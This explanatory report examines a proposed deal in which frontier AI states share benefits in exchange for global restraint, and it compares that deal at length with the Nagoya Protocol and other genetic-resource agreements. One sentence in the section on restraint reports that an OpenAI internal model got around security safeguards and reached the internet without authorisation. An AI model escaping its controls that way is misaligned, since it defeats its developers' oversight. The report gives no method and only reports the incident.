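# Trading shared AI benefits for restraint on advanced AI, and what genetic-resource agreements teach about it

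## What would an AI benefit-sharing bargain trade, and why compare it with genetic resources?

An AI benefit-sharing bargain is a proposed international agreement in which the countries and companies that build the most capable AI models would limit or delay part of that work and share the gains from AI. In return, countries without such companies would join the agreement, comply with it and help enforce it. No such agreement exists yet.

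The proposal responds to how few actors build the most advanced AI models. The companies that do, called frontier developers, work mostly in the United States and China, the two main frontier states. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the American share of the world's AI compute, the computing power needed to train and run models, at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. Most other countries, the excluded countries, have no frontier developer on their territory and little say over those that exist.

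Frontier states would agree to limit or delay developing or spreading AI capabilities beyond a set level. They would also share benefits, which could be money, access to models, or the means to build them. In return, excluded countries would join the agreement, comply with it and help enforce it, for instance by reporting the AI chips on their territory or by turning away a developer that wanted to escape the limits. For the bargain to hold, frontier states must be able to withhold at least some of the benefits from a country that stays out or cheats.

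Much of the interest in sharing AI's benefits is unrelated to restraint. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis's summary of a report from the research organisation GovAI, identifies three motives: economic growth in poorer countries, technological self-determination, and the geopolitical aims of leading states. Trading benefits for restraint falls mainly under the third. Leading states could make access to AI conditional on common safety rules. Sharing benefits could also make "losing" an AI race seem less damaging, which would give those who are behind less reason to cut corners on safety. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, also treats shared AI resources as a way to attract states that are not at the forefront.

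### What restraint could mean

One detailed proposal for restraint is a cap on training compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a treaty. It was drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley organisation that regards AI far beyond human ability as an extinction risk. The treaty would prohibit training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and be monitored, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The cap is low enough that nobody could lawfully repeat the training run of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took roughly 4 × 10^24 operations, although everybody could go on using existing models.

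A fixed cap also becomes less restrictive over time, because better methods achieve the same capability with less compute. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that needs ten times the permitted compute today would fit under the cap in about two years at the low estimate, or about seven months at the high one. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict some AI research and ban clusters of more than 16 top-end chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored sites.

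Restraint could also mean a ban on transferring dangerous models. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, Barnett writes, but a single cluster of a few chips can run it, and the trained parameters of the largest open models fit in about one terabyte. Nobody can reliably prove to another state that every copy is gone. Above some level of danger, a transfer ban would rule out open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. This would directly hurt excluded countries. Clare and colleagues note that users in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times. This availability also makes the bargain harder to strike, because a promise of access to models is a weak reason to sign while good models are free to download.

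The mildest form of restraint is a delay, and one is under way. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced that it had put off pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wants time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human values and intentions. According to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. It has also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it for research on better ones. More than 100 staff are moving to safety and security work.

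OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models, in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without authorisation, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Leading companies now practise restraint, though only for weeks at a time. By the time of OpenAI's delay, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism for slowing frontier development if needed (Fortune, 2026).

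None of this amounts to a bargain. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls the company's steps voluntary and unilateral. No government gave anything in exchange for them, and no other country can hold Anthropic to its January date. Amodei also rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. His earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), set out three steps: independent evaluators inside each company, coordination among developers in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. As he summarises them, none includes a benefit for excluded countries.

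A treaty that relied on delays would also need a way to tell whether a developer had delayed its work or just moved on to the next stage as planned. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked, without evidence, whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and be turning to the later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway.

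### Why countries that build no frontier models might matter

A developer that slows down alone soon falls behind. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei says American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. Scher and colleagues apply the same reasoning to states, estimating in 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcement anywhere else, the next closest actor would likely catch up in a couple of years.

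On those estimates, a two-country deal works for a while and then depends on third parties. The next closest actor is presumably in a country with money, chips and trained researchers, which describes only a few of the excluded countries. The others can mainly offer, or refuse, to monitor chips and researchers on their territory. Barnett points out that most AI chips are in American data centres, but that the absolute number in smaller countries is growing fast. The absolute number matters because enough untracked chips, wherever they are, could support a secret training run. Researchers could likewise move to a state that declined to monitor them. Diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough to manage a handful of uncooperative governments, but would not be enough to manage a large number with substantial hardware.

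This makes a fair case that buy-in has some value, but it does not show that frontier states must offer benefits to get it. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly all other states. They mention access to AI infrastructure as an inducement, but their plan also keeps sanctions in reserve. If pressure is easy to apply and works, there is little need for a bargain. Barnett gives a reason to doubt that pressure will always work. The plan assumes that the United States and China can each bring their allies along, which becomes less likely if more states stop aligning clearly with either. Frontier states would then have to offer more to get buy-in.

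### Access and benefit-sharing in one example

For decades, governments have promised future benefits in exchange for cooperation in another field. Suppose a drug company wants to test the leaves of a shrub that grows in one tropical country. The shrub is a genetic resource, meaning plant, animal, microbial or viral material whose genes are or could be valuable. Under the rule of access and benefit-sharing, anyone who uses a country's genetic resources needs its permission and must share the resulting benefits with it.

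Before collecting anything, the company (the user) asks the government of the provider country for permission and explains that it is looking for a drug. Permission given in advance, with knowledge of the intended use, is called prior informed consent. The two sides then sign a contract, called the mutually agreed terms. It might let the company study the leaves but not pass them on, and require it to train local botanists now and pay 2% of any sales later. Eleven years later, the company sells a drug based on a compound from the leaves and must pay the royalty. If the tests had found nothing, the country would have received the training but no money.

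The main treaty behind this procedure is the Nagoya Protocol, which governments adopted in 2010 as a supplement to the Convention on Biological Diversity. According to the European Commission's *Sharing nature's genetic resources*, it aims to create a clear and binding framework for how researchers and companies access genetic resources and share the benefits.

The contract in the example covers leaves, but if someone puts the shrub's gene sequences in a public database, another company can download them and perhaps make the compound in yeast without dealing with the provider country. Such data are called digital sequence information. They are one reason governments have looked to a common fund, which all users pay into under one set of rules, instead of a separate contract with each provider country.

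### Why the comparison is worth making

The complaint that produced these rules resembles the one that excluded countries now make about AI. According to Dialogue Earth, genetic resources were considered the common heritage of humankind before the 1980s, open to anyone without restriction. Developing countries had the species but lacked the technology to exploit them, and richer countries got the benefits. Similarly, a few firms now hold the technology for AI, and Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, warn that AI's current course risks leaving billions of people without meaningful access to its benefits.

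In both cases the parties also bargain over gains that mostly lie in the future. Amodei, who heads a company that sells AI, believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. That is a forecast, and a country that accepted a share of those gains as payment would not know how much it was getting. *"Green gold" in the digital age*, from the German aid organisation Welthungerhilfe, reports two explanations for how little benefit-sharing there was from genetic resources before the Nagoya Protocol: products take time to emerge from basic research, and not every biological innovation earns large profits. Many people also blamed users for breaking the rules. A provider country that receives nothing has trouble telling whether it was cheated or there was nothing to share. An AI agreement built on a percentage of future profits could create the same suspicion.

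In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) compare AI benefit-sharing with the exchange of genetic resources in global health. They write that poorer countries usually fail to get the benefits of research that uses their genetic resources, including pandemic products, in return for providing them. They see the discussion about AI heading the same way, towards more concentrated power. Their paper is a short opinion piece without figures on what the agreements paid, so it is more useful as a warning than as a conclusive assessment.

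### Where the two cases differ

A country that provides genetic resources has leverage because it can withhold something users need. The Convention on Biological Diversity recognises each state's sovereignty over its biological resources, so a government can refuse access, and a company that needs a particular plant has to come to terms. Excluded countries have no obvious equivalent, since a frontier developer can train its next model without asking most governments for anything. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India might be able to make demands because it has a huge market open to technology companies, but they also say that the bargaining power of poorer states still needs to be mapped.

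Countries could use their buy-in as leverage, since a country able to host unmonitored chips can threaten to do so. That would reward countries roughly in proportion to the trouble they could cause. The poorest countries would probably gain the most from a share, but they would have the least leverage because they have no data centres and few researchers.

The two bargains also trade different things. Genetic-resource agreements exchange access for benefits. The drug company pays for permission to do something it wants to do, and the more it sells, the more there is to share. In the AI bargain, a frontier developer would both share benefits and hold back, in return for the other side's buy-in. Holding back could shrink or delay the gains it had promised to share. Scher and colleagues reduce this problem by leaving existing models in use, which protects today's benefits but not those of models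 that nobody would be allowed to train.

A frontier state is unlikely to accept such terms unless it already wants restraint and fears that others would undercut it. It would then be trading benefits for assurance that the rest of the world was holding back too. Genetic-resource agreements provide a long record of how governments write promises to share benefits, police them and try to collect what they are owed. But these agreements never required a user not to develop a drug, so evidence on whether benefits can secure restraint has to come from other treaties.

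## How were the genetic-resource agreements negotiated?

The old rule that genetic resources belonged to everybody helped produce the Green Revolution, in which scientists from India, Mexico, the Philippines and the United States bred high-yield cereals after the Second World War by sharing seeds freely across borders. Rourke, Halabi and colleagues, in *The Nagoya Protocol and the Legal Structure of Global Biogenomic Research*, cite an estimate that developing countries would have produced almost 20% less food without the international and national breeding programmes behind it.

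But much of the exchange was one-way. Researchers from Europe and North America often took samples home and shared little of what they made from them, and most of the gene banks that stored poor countries' crop varieties were in industrialised countries. Cultural Survival, which campaigns for indigenous peoples' rights, gives the example of American barley, which gets its protection against yellow dwarf disease from an Ethiopian farmers' variety. Soybeans bred from Korean material might save American agriculture $100–500 million in processing costs. Under the common-heritage rule, neither Ethiopia nor Korea could claim a share of the benefits.

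Patents led to a dispute over this imbalance. In trade talks, rich countries pressed every country to respect patents on microbes and plant breeders' rights, which would let a company own a product made from material that the source country had given away. Developing countries responded with accusations of "biopiracy", the use of genetic resources, or of local knowledge about them, without permission or payment. They argued that if the product was property, the raw material was too.

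### The Merck contract

Costa Rica tried selling access by private contract before any treaty existed. In September 1991 its National Biodiversity Institute (INBio), a non-profit founded in 1989 to catalogue the country's species, signed an agreement with the American drug company Merck. According to Utne Reader's *Pharmaceutical Giant Shares the Wealth*, INBio would supply chemical extracts from wild plants, insects and microorganisms, and Merck would provide a two-year research and sampling budget of $1.14 million, technical help and training, and royalties on any product it sold. GRAIN's *Conservationists or corsairs*, an early criticism of the deal, objects that Merck also got the exclusive right to evaluate and develop the samples.

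INBio's director, Gámez, explains in *The Link Between Biodiversity and Sustainable Development* that at least 10% of the research budget went directly to the environment ministry for conservation. The ministry would also get half of any royalties and half of any milestone payments, which are due when a candidate product passes a set stage of development.

Expectations were far higher than the initial sums. In *Amid controversy and irony, Costa Rica's INBio surrenders biodiversity collections and lands*, Hammond (2015) quotes Gámez telling American radio in 1992 that such deals could earn Costa Rica more than the $300 million a year it got from coffee. INBio's leaders spoke of 10 to 20 major new drugs.

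By about 2003, INBio had signed more than 20 agreements with industry. The research budgets from all its collaborations totaled nearly $10.8 million over about 12 years, and most of that paid for the research itself. Just over $600,000 had gone to the ministry for conservation under the 10% rule. No royalties had arrived, and Gámez thought it was too early to expect any because a new drug took around 11 years and more than $800 million to develop. He valued the training and technology at least as highly as the money. Costa Rica also drew on INBio's experience when it wrote its 1998 biodiversity law.

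The royalties never came, so the ministry never received the half it was due. Merck renewed the agreement three times, most recently in 1998, according to Lesser and Krattiger. By 2008 Merck had left the agreement, Hammond writes, and in 2011 it gave away its library of natural compounds. In 2015 INBio could no longer pay for the upkeep of its 3.5 million specimens and handed them to the state, which also paid INBio about $9.35 million for its biodiversity theme park.

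Hammond, writing for the Third World Network, concludes that schemes relying on drug royalties will probably fail. The network is an advocacy group that opposes leaving benefit-sharing to private contracts. One institute is weak evidence for a general rule, especially since it also lost money on a theme park. But the lack of royalties is documented, even though Costa Rica had a capable negotiator, a willing buyer and about 5% of the world's species.

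### What the Convention exchanged

Governments were already negotiating the Convention on Biological Diversity when Merck signed its contract, and they agreed on the text before they could know how little the contract would pay. The UN Environment Programme had appointed a group of experts in 1989 to draft the treaty. According to the Convention's *History of the Convention*, the experts were told to consider "the need to share costs and benefits between developed and developing countries". Negotiators adopted the text in Nairobi on 22 May 1992, two weeks before the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, where governments were due to sign it.

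Under the Convention, every country took on conservation duties, such as drawing up national plans, monitoring species and protecting habitats. These duties apply only "as far as possible and as appropriate", but they could be expensive for countries with many species. Costa Rica was devoting nearly a third of its territory to conservation, which meant giving up short-term income from logging or farming that land. In return, species-rich countries got promises of technology and money, and legal control over their genetic resources.

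The State Department explained the terms article by article in the U.S. Senate's *Convention on Biological Diversity* (1993). Article 15 makes access to genetic resources depend on prior informed consent and mutually agreed terms, though each government should try to make access easier for other members. The resource user's government must take measures "with the aim of" sharing research results and commercial benefits fairly with the provider.

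Article 16 requires members to provide or facilitate access to technology that helps conservation or makes use of genetic resources, and developing countries should get it on "fair and most favourable terms". If the technology is patented, the terms must be consistent with "adequate and effective" protection of the patent. Members must also cooperate so that patents support the Convention's aims and do not run counter to them. A company could therefore read Article 16 as a guarantee of its patents, while a developing country could read it as a reason to limit them.

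Under Article 19, which covers biotechnology, countries that supply genetic resources should be able to take part in the research, where feasible on their own territory, and should get fair access to the results, again on mutually agreed terms. Because that condition recurs throughout the exchange, a provider gained the right to refuse and to bargain, but no guaranteed minimum if it bargained badly.

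Article 20 commits developed countries to provide "new and additional" funds for developing countries' extra costs of carrying out the Convention. It adds that how far developing countries meet their commitments will depend on whether developed countries deliver the money and technology. The State Department described this as a statement of fact, but a developing country could also read it as permission to do less if the money did not come. Down To Earth's *South gains words but loses its genes* reports that donors insisted on running the Convention's fund through the Global Environment Facility, which they controlled. Indian officials defended the text as a set of fair principles whose details would follow.

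Some developing countries saw the Convention as one half of a wider trade. India Environment Portal's *The biotech brigands* quotes a spokesperson who said they had signed it to get the rightful value of their genetic material, in exchange for sharing the burden of the climate and ozone treaties. The spokesperson complained that industrialised countries were not keeping their part of the bargain on technology and funds.

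### Why the United States signed but never ratified

The United States was the only country to refuse to sign at Rio, according to the Associated Press' *U.S. Reverses Bush's Rejection of Environmental Pact*. President George Bush's administration objected that the text treated patents as an obstacle to technology transfer rather than a precondition for it. The administration also disliked the funding rules and the treatment of biotechnology.

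President Bill Clinton's administration signed the Convention on Biological Diversity in June 1993 and tried to address the objections by interpreting the text. Merck helped set up a working group of companies, environmental organisations and policy institutes, and the State Department took up the group's interpretation. The administration then proposed attaching seven "understandings" to ratification. One defined "fair and most favourable terms" as terms that all parties to a transaction accept voluntarily. Under another, the other members could not set the size of American contributions. On this reading, American companies would owe only what they had agreed to in contracts.

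That won over the drug and biotechnology industries. *Convention on Biological Diversity* (Pell, 1994), a speech by the chairman of the Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, includes letters of support from Merck, the seed trade and others. Some had a direct interest in access. According to a fact sheet for farmers, biodiversity had added $3.2 billion in value to the $11 billion annual soybean crop, and some foreign collections had already shut out American researchers.

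The committee approved the Convention by 16 votes to 3 in the summer of 1994. On 5 August, 35 senators asked for a delay. They wanted to know whether the treaty could affect livestock policy or the Endangered Species Act, and why it allowed no reservations. They also argued that the United States would have considerable influence as a major funder even without a vote. The State Department answered within three days. However, ratification requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so 34 opponents are enough to block it. The full Senate never approved the Convention.

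According to press reports cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Biological Diversity Treaty*, India told American officials in April 1995 that it would seek to block US access to biological resources if the United States did not ratify the treaty. By then 118 countries had ratified it. The Senate still did not act. One country's threat is weak evidence of what providers could do together, but it suggests that control of a resource has little effect on legislators who do not feel the loss.

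The United States still attends meetings of the biodiversity treaty but cannot vote in them, according to Scientific American. The treaty failed to win Senate approval even though the president, the Senate committee and the affected industries supported it, and the administration had interpreted the text in a way that removed most of its burdens. A treaty on AI would also need a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

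### The disputes on the way to Nagoya

The Convention left benefit-sharing to national laws and individual contracts, and complaints of biopiracy continued. Chee's *Mixed reactions on new access and benefit-sharing treaty* gives the fullest account of what followed, told from the developing countries' side. Developed countries would accept only voluntary guidelines, which governments adopted in 2002. That year 12 species-rich countries formed the Like-Minded Megadiverse Countries, a bloc that grew to 17 and included Brazil, China and India. They persuaded a world summit in Johannesburg to call for an international regime. Formal talks began after a decision in 2004, although the European Union, Canada, Australia and Switzerland had wanted to postpone them.

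African countries negotiated as a separate group and wanted a binding treaty that covered technology transfer. A group of Asian and Pacific countries, formed in 2009, took a harder line. Developed countries wanted to balance benefit-sharing against easier access. The Asian and Pacific group replied that outsiders had been taking material freely since colonial times, and that the treaty was meant to correct this.

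The hardest dispute over scope came from the Convention's definition of genetic material as material containing "functional units of heredity", in effect DNA. A leaf contains DNA, but an extract made with alcohol does not. Alcohol extracts are widely used because they preserve the active compounds well, and INBio itself supplied extracts. A company that bought only the extract could therefore argue that it had never used a genetic resource. Developing countries wanted the treaty to cover such "derivatives" explicitly.

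Developing countries also wanted a share of the benefits from new uses of material that had already left their territory. Botanical gardens, companies and research institutes, mostly in rich countries, held collections of it built up over some 400 years. This mattered a great deal, because anyone who could get material from an old collection did not need to ask the country of origin. The Swiss food company Nestlé, for example, had applied for patents on cosmetic uses of rooibos, a South African plant that anyone can buy as tea in a supermarket. Developed countries also wanted to exempt, to varying degrees, viruses and other pathogens used to make vaccines.

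The co-chairs of the talks called compliance the "core of the core". A provider country cannot inspect a laboratory abroad, so it depends on the user's government to check compliance. Developing countries wanted every member to make its patent office a checkpoint, where applicants would have to show that they had permission for the genetic resources they had used. All the developed countries except Norway resisted.

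### How Japan got a text through

The 2010 negotiations began in March in Cali, Colombia, with a draft by the co-chairs. Delegates went through it twice in Montreal in July, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–16 July 2010* (2010). They were due to adopt the result at the Convention's conference in Nagoya, Japan, from 18 to 29 October. When the conference opened, the main disputed passages were still in square brackets, which mark wording that somebody opposes. The word "derivatives" was still in brackets in many paragraphs on 26 October, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Biodiversity Benefit Sharing Treaty Negotiators Tackle New Text As Clock Ticks* (2010). By then, negotiators had missed a 22 October deadline and several extensions.

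Nijar writes in *The Nagoya Protocol on Access and Benefit Sharing of Genetic Resources* that the EU and Brazil had begun secret talks with Japan's approval, and late on 27 October brought in Norway and Namibia, which represented the African countries. Everyone else kept negotiating in the official rooms. At noon the next day, the EU and Brazil presented wording on derivatives to a small meeting. The EU's negotiator said it would cover 97.5% to 98% of cases. Peru's negotiator asked who had calculated that, and pointed out that the unusual cases might be the most valuable.

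Nijar was Malaysia's chief negotiator and had often spoken for the Asian and Pacific group, which had no seat in the private talks, so his account is probably somewhat bitter. But *Daily report for 28 October 2010* (2010), by Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a service that covers UN environmental talks, also mentions a rumoured "secret" meeting and describes the same deal. The deal included a multilateral mechanism for material acquired before the Protocol, benefit-sharing for derivatives linked to genetic resources that a country had provided, and fast access to pathogens in emergencies with faster benefit-sharing. Nijar says Brazil and the African countries accepted the rest of the text in return.

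On the evening of 28 October, Japan's delegation openly announced that, if the talks stayed deadlocked, it would meet the regional groups in the morning and then put a text without brackets to the full conference. It handed out that text on 29 October, and Japan's environment minister, Ryu Matsumoto, persuaded the groups to accept it. Chee notes that negotiators had already agreed on much of it in the open talks. The conference adopted the text after midnight. Bolivia, Cuba, Ecuador and Venezuela recorded their rejection but did not block it.

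| Dispute | What the Protocol provides | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Access procedures | Provider countries must give clear rules, written decisions within a reasonable time, and permits | Settled in detail |
| Equal treatment of foreign and domestic applicants, a Canadian demand | Rules must be "fair and non-arbitrary" | Settled; Canada's wording dropped |
| Checkpoints in user countries | Each country chooses at least one "effective" checkpoint | Patent offices not required; strength left to each country |
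| Publicly available traditional knowledge | A mention in the preamble | Settled; no duty to share benefits |
| Derivatives | A definition of "utilisation" open to more than one reading | Left vague |
| Older collections | No cut-off date | Left vague |
| Benefits with no identifiable provider | Members "consider the need for" a global mechanism | Postponed, with no timetable |
| Pathogens | Members pay "due regard" to health emergencies | Left vague |

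The Nagoya Protocol is most precise about the duties of provider countries, which have to run an orderly permit system, and looser about what user countries owe. It sets no cut-off date for when material was obtained. François Meienberg and Christine von Weizsäcker, two campaigners writing alongside Chee, took this to mean that the Protocol covered new uses of old collections. But the State Department had told the Senate in 1993 that the Convention itself did not govern material obtained before it took effect, and a user could apply the same reasoning to the Protocol.

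### What produced agreement

Users negotiated because providers controlled access to genetic resources. American seed and drug companies backed the Convention partly because they feared losing access to foreign material. But providers did not get strong terms, because users already had large collections at home, and a company that found one country too demanding could often look for a similar plant or microbe in another.

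Linking the Protocol to two other documents probably did more to get it adopted. The same conference was meant to approve a ten-year strategic plan for biodiversity and a strategy for financing it. According to ritimo's *Questions & Answers with Krystyna Swiderska on the Nagoya Protocol*, the main bloc of developing countries and China had repeatedly said they would sign neither without a benefit-sharing protocol. Nijar reports that African negotiators were still threatening to hold up both documents on the last morning. Japan, as host, therefore faced the risk that the whole conference would fail.

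The deadline mattered because of that package. Earlier dates had passed without effect, and many negotiators were willing to carry on into 2011. They had a precedent, since governments had failed to finish the Convention's first protocol, on genetically modified organisms, at the meeting in Cartagena and adopted it at a later session. More time might have produced clearer wording, or no agreement. Vague wording let governments that still disagreed accept the text that night, but they had the same arguments again when they came to apply it.

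Linking one issue to another is the more useful precedent for excluded countries. They have no resource comparable to the plants, but they have votes in other negotiations where frontier states want something. Linkage worked in Nagoya because the conference decided by consensus and the other side badly wanted the rest of the package. It gave developing countries much less leverage over the United States, which had no vote and no obligation to carry out what the others agreed.

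## How is the Nagoya Protocol enforced, and what has it paid?

The Nagoya Protocol took effect in October 2014 and had 142 members by March 2026. It has no inspectors, and its compliance committee can advise governments but cannot impose fines. A provider country grants permission to use its genetic resources under its own law, then relies on the government of the user's country to check that the user has that permission.

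### From collection to sale

Suppose the drug company in the shrub example is German. It applies for permission to the authority in charge of access in the provider country, often an office of the environment ministry. If an indigenous community has the right to grant access to the plant, the company needs that community's consent as well. According to the CBD Secretariat's *Analysis of information from the national reports and other sources* (2026), 74 members require prior informed consent in at least some cases, and 21 have decided not to require it.

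The company and the provider then agree the terms. For example, one Ethiopian contract required $50,000 in advance, a licence fee of $2,000 a year and a royalty of 3.5% of net profits. Because the royalty is a share of profits, Ethiopia would get no royalty from a product that sold well but lost money.

Once the terms are signed, the provider country issues a permit. When it publishes the permit on the ABS Clearing-House, the Protocol's online register, the permit becomes an internationally recognised certificate of compliance. The company can show this certificate to officials anywhere as proof that it had consent and a contract. The certificate is valid only for the user and use it names, according to *Regulation (EU) No 511/2014* (2014), which applies the Protocol in the European Union. If the company later wanted to put the compound in a face cream, it might have to ask for consent again.

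The register held 146 certificates in 2018 and 6,269 in March 2026. Governments reported issuing about 24,000 permits, so most have no certificate, although some were ordinary export permits that did not need one.

Once the company begins research on the leaves in Germany, EU rules require it to declare that it has taken reasonable care to establish that it got them legally. It makes this declaration at up to two checkpoints, the first if it receives outside funding for the research and the second at the final stage of developing a product. The German authority then sends the provider country a notice called a checkpoint communiqué. A company that pays for its own research skips the first checkpoint, so the provider country might hear nothing until the drug is almost ready for sale.

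If a foreign company sells the drug but does not pay the royalty, the provider country has a contract dispute with that company. The Protocol requires members to make their courts available for such disputes, and the contract may name a court or an arbitrator. Malawi's model contract calls for negotiation, then mediation, then binding arbitration. Palau gives its own courts exclusive jurisdiction unless both sides choose arbitration in Palau. But a judgment from Palau has little effect unless a court in a country where the company has assets will enforce it. Fewer than half of the members report having measures for recognising foreign judgments. The CBD Secretariat found little experience of disputes over these contracts, so it is hard to tell how well the remedies work.

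### Why enforcement depends on the user's country

A provider country cannot inspect laboratories abroad, so the Protocol obliges each member to ensure that anyone using foreign genetic resources on its territory got them with the consent and contract the provider country requires. In the 2010 talks, developing countries called for patent offices to do this checking, but had to settle for "effective" checkpoints that each government could choose.

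By March 2026, only 65 of the 142 members had at least one checkpoint, and only 33 had a checkpoint that had received any information from users. Fifteen members had published a total of 371 communiqués, about one for every 17 certificates. Not every certificate should lead to a communiqué, since much of the material never reaches a country with checkpoints or a stage that requires a declaration. Even so, a provider country that issues a permit will usually hear nothing more about it through the official channel.

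User countries also decide what their checks cover. The EU's rules apply only if a state has sovereign rights over the material, the user obtained it in a country that belongs to the Protocol, and that country had regulated access, according to Germany's Federal Agency for Nature Conservation, BfN (2021). The user must also have obtained it on or after 12 October 2014 (BfN, 2021, in another leaflet).

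For users in the EU, the cut-off date settles how the rules treat old collections, which the negotiators in Nagoya left vague. A German company that finds the shrub in a botanical garden's 1950s collection can study it without making any declaration.

The condition about regulated access hurts countries that have been slow to legislate, because the German authority has nothing to enforce if the provider country never passed an access law. The EU leaves penalties to its member states, according to the ABS Clearing-House, so the same breach can be punished more heavily in one country than in another. The United States never joined the Convention or the Protocol, so an American company that took the shrub without permission would face no checkpoint at home.

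An AI agreement would have a similar weakness if it relied on each frontier state to check whether its own companies had shared what they owed, because the state would gain little from finding a breach.

### Inspections, fines and court cases

Germany has published an unusually detailed record of its checks. Bundesregierung (2021), the federal government's report to parliament for July 2020 to June 2021, covers written inspections of ten research institutions, which together had 78 faculties, chairs and institutes to check. Inspectors also visited a biotechnology company. They found six breaches during the year, five in basic research and one at a crop-protection company. Two of the research bodies later obtained the missing documents. Eight cases were open at the end of the period, including two from earlier checks in which the agency had started proceedings for a fine.

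The agency had nine posts for this work, one of them vacant. Its staff had to read long lists of publications to decide whether research counted as "utilisation" of a genetic resource, and then question the researchers in detail, often several times. German users filed nine declarations at the research-funding stage that year, the same number as Bundestag papers record for the year before. Germany had received one declaration at the product stage since the rules began, and it was unnecessary because the genetic resources came from Germany, which does not regulate access to them.

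By 2026 Germany had imposed fines in two cases. In others, users produced the documents late, or the German authority had to drop the case because the provider country did not answer when asked whether its law had been broken. The United Kingdom, which kept the EU's rules after leaving, has sent 12 advisory letters to users who had not complied. Its data scientists built a tool that screened 62,973 research projects, too many to check by hand, for ones that might fall under the Protocol. Only 19 members in all reported finding and dealing with a breach of their rules on genetic resources.

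The CBD Secretariat describes the level of identified non-compliance as very low, but few countries look for it. The German inspectors found missing paperwork among a fairly small group, but they chose whom to inspect by risk, so their results cannot be generalized to all laboratories. The European Union is assessing the regulation and may update it, according to Inf'OGM's *Ongoing european legal initiatives (GMO, patents, DSI, seeds, biotech…)*.

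India and Brazil have mostly enforced their rules as provider countries, against companies their own officials can reach. In India's best-known case, Uttarakhand's state biodiversity board demanded about 20 million rupees (roughly $290,000) from Divya Pharmacy, a maker of traditional medicines, for the plants it used. Divya argued that only foreign companies had to share benefits, but the state's High Court ruled in December 2018 that Indian companies had to pay too. In 2023 India's parliament softened the law, replacing criminal penalties with fines and exempting practitioners of traditional medicine from some duties.

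India also has some duties as a user country. It had received 41 declarations about the use of foreign material, according to Khan Global Studies, an exam-coaching company that summarises the government's figures.

In 2010 Brazil's environmental agency fined the cosmetics company Natura 21 million reais, then about $12 million, for researching native species without authorisation. Natura had built its brand on Amazonian ingredients and on paying the communities that supplied them. It contested the fine and complained that the authorities took far too long to process applications. A 2015 law replaced most advance permits with online registration, set the usual payment at 1% of net revenue from the finished product, and let companies that had broken the old rules settle. The fine was about six times what Brazil has since reported receiving from some 25 years of benefit-sharing.

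### What governments have received

Until 2026 nobody could add up the payments, because governments had not reported them consistently. The first national reports under the Protocol were due on 28 February 2026. Van Vooren and Gevrenova, lawyers at the firm Covington & Burling, reviewed the 103 reports that governments had uploaded by mid-year. They counted 65 countries with national laws on access and benefit-sharing, of which 22 reported receiving money. Those 22 reported a total of about $54 million, including about $4 million for traditional knowledge about plants and other resources.

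| Country | Money reported | Period covered | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | $35.1 million | about 8 years | $4.2 million |
| Costa Rica | $5.3 million | about 7 years | $742,000 |
| South Africa | $4.6 million | nearly 8 years | $600,000 |
| Indonesia | $2.4 million | about 7 years | $340,000 |
| Brazil | $2.0 million | about 25 years | $80,000 |
| All others | about $4.6 million | varies | – |

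That comes to about $6.2 million a year for the whole world, or $96,000 for each country that has a law. Even this may overstate what the Protocol has raised, because Brazil's figure covers years long before it joined in 2021, and Brazilian law would have required the payments anyway.

Covington advises drug, food and cosmetics companies on these rules, and Van Vooren represents industry on the steering committee of a UN biodiversity fund. But the CBD Secretariat arrived at almost the same total, about $53 million, using the 96 reports received by 9 March and separate reports under the Convention. Twenty-eight members said they had received money, and 23 gave amounts. India, Costa Rica and South Africa accounted for more than four-fifths of the total, while ten members reported less than $100,000 each.

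The agreement between the two counts suggests the arithmetic is right, but both depend on what governments reported. Some governments gave different figures in their two reports. Others treated the amounts as confidential, as South Korea did to protect trade secrets, or had no system for tracking payments. The Secretariat's $53 million is the midpoint between a low and a high reading of unclear entries. Governments have also filed more reports since then, and the ABS Clearing-House's *National Report on the Implementation of the Nagoya Protocol* now lists 113. The true figure could be a good deal higher, but it would have to be many times higher to change the overall conclusion.

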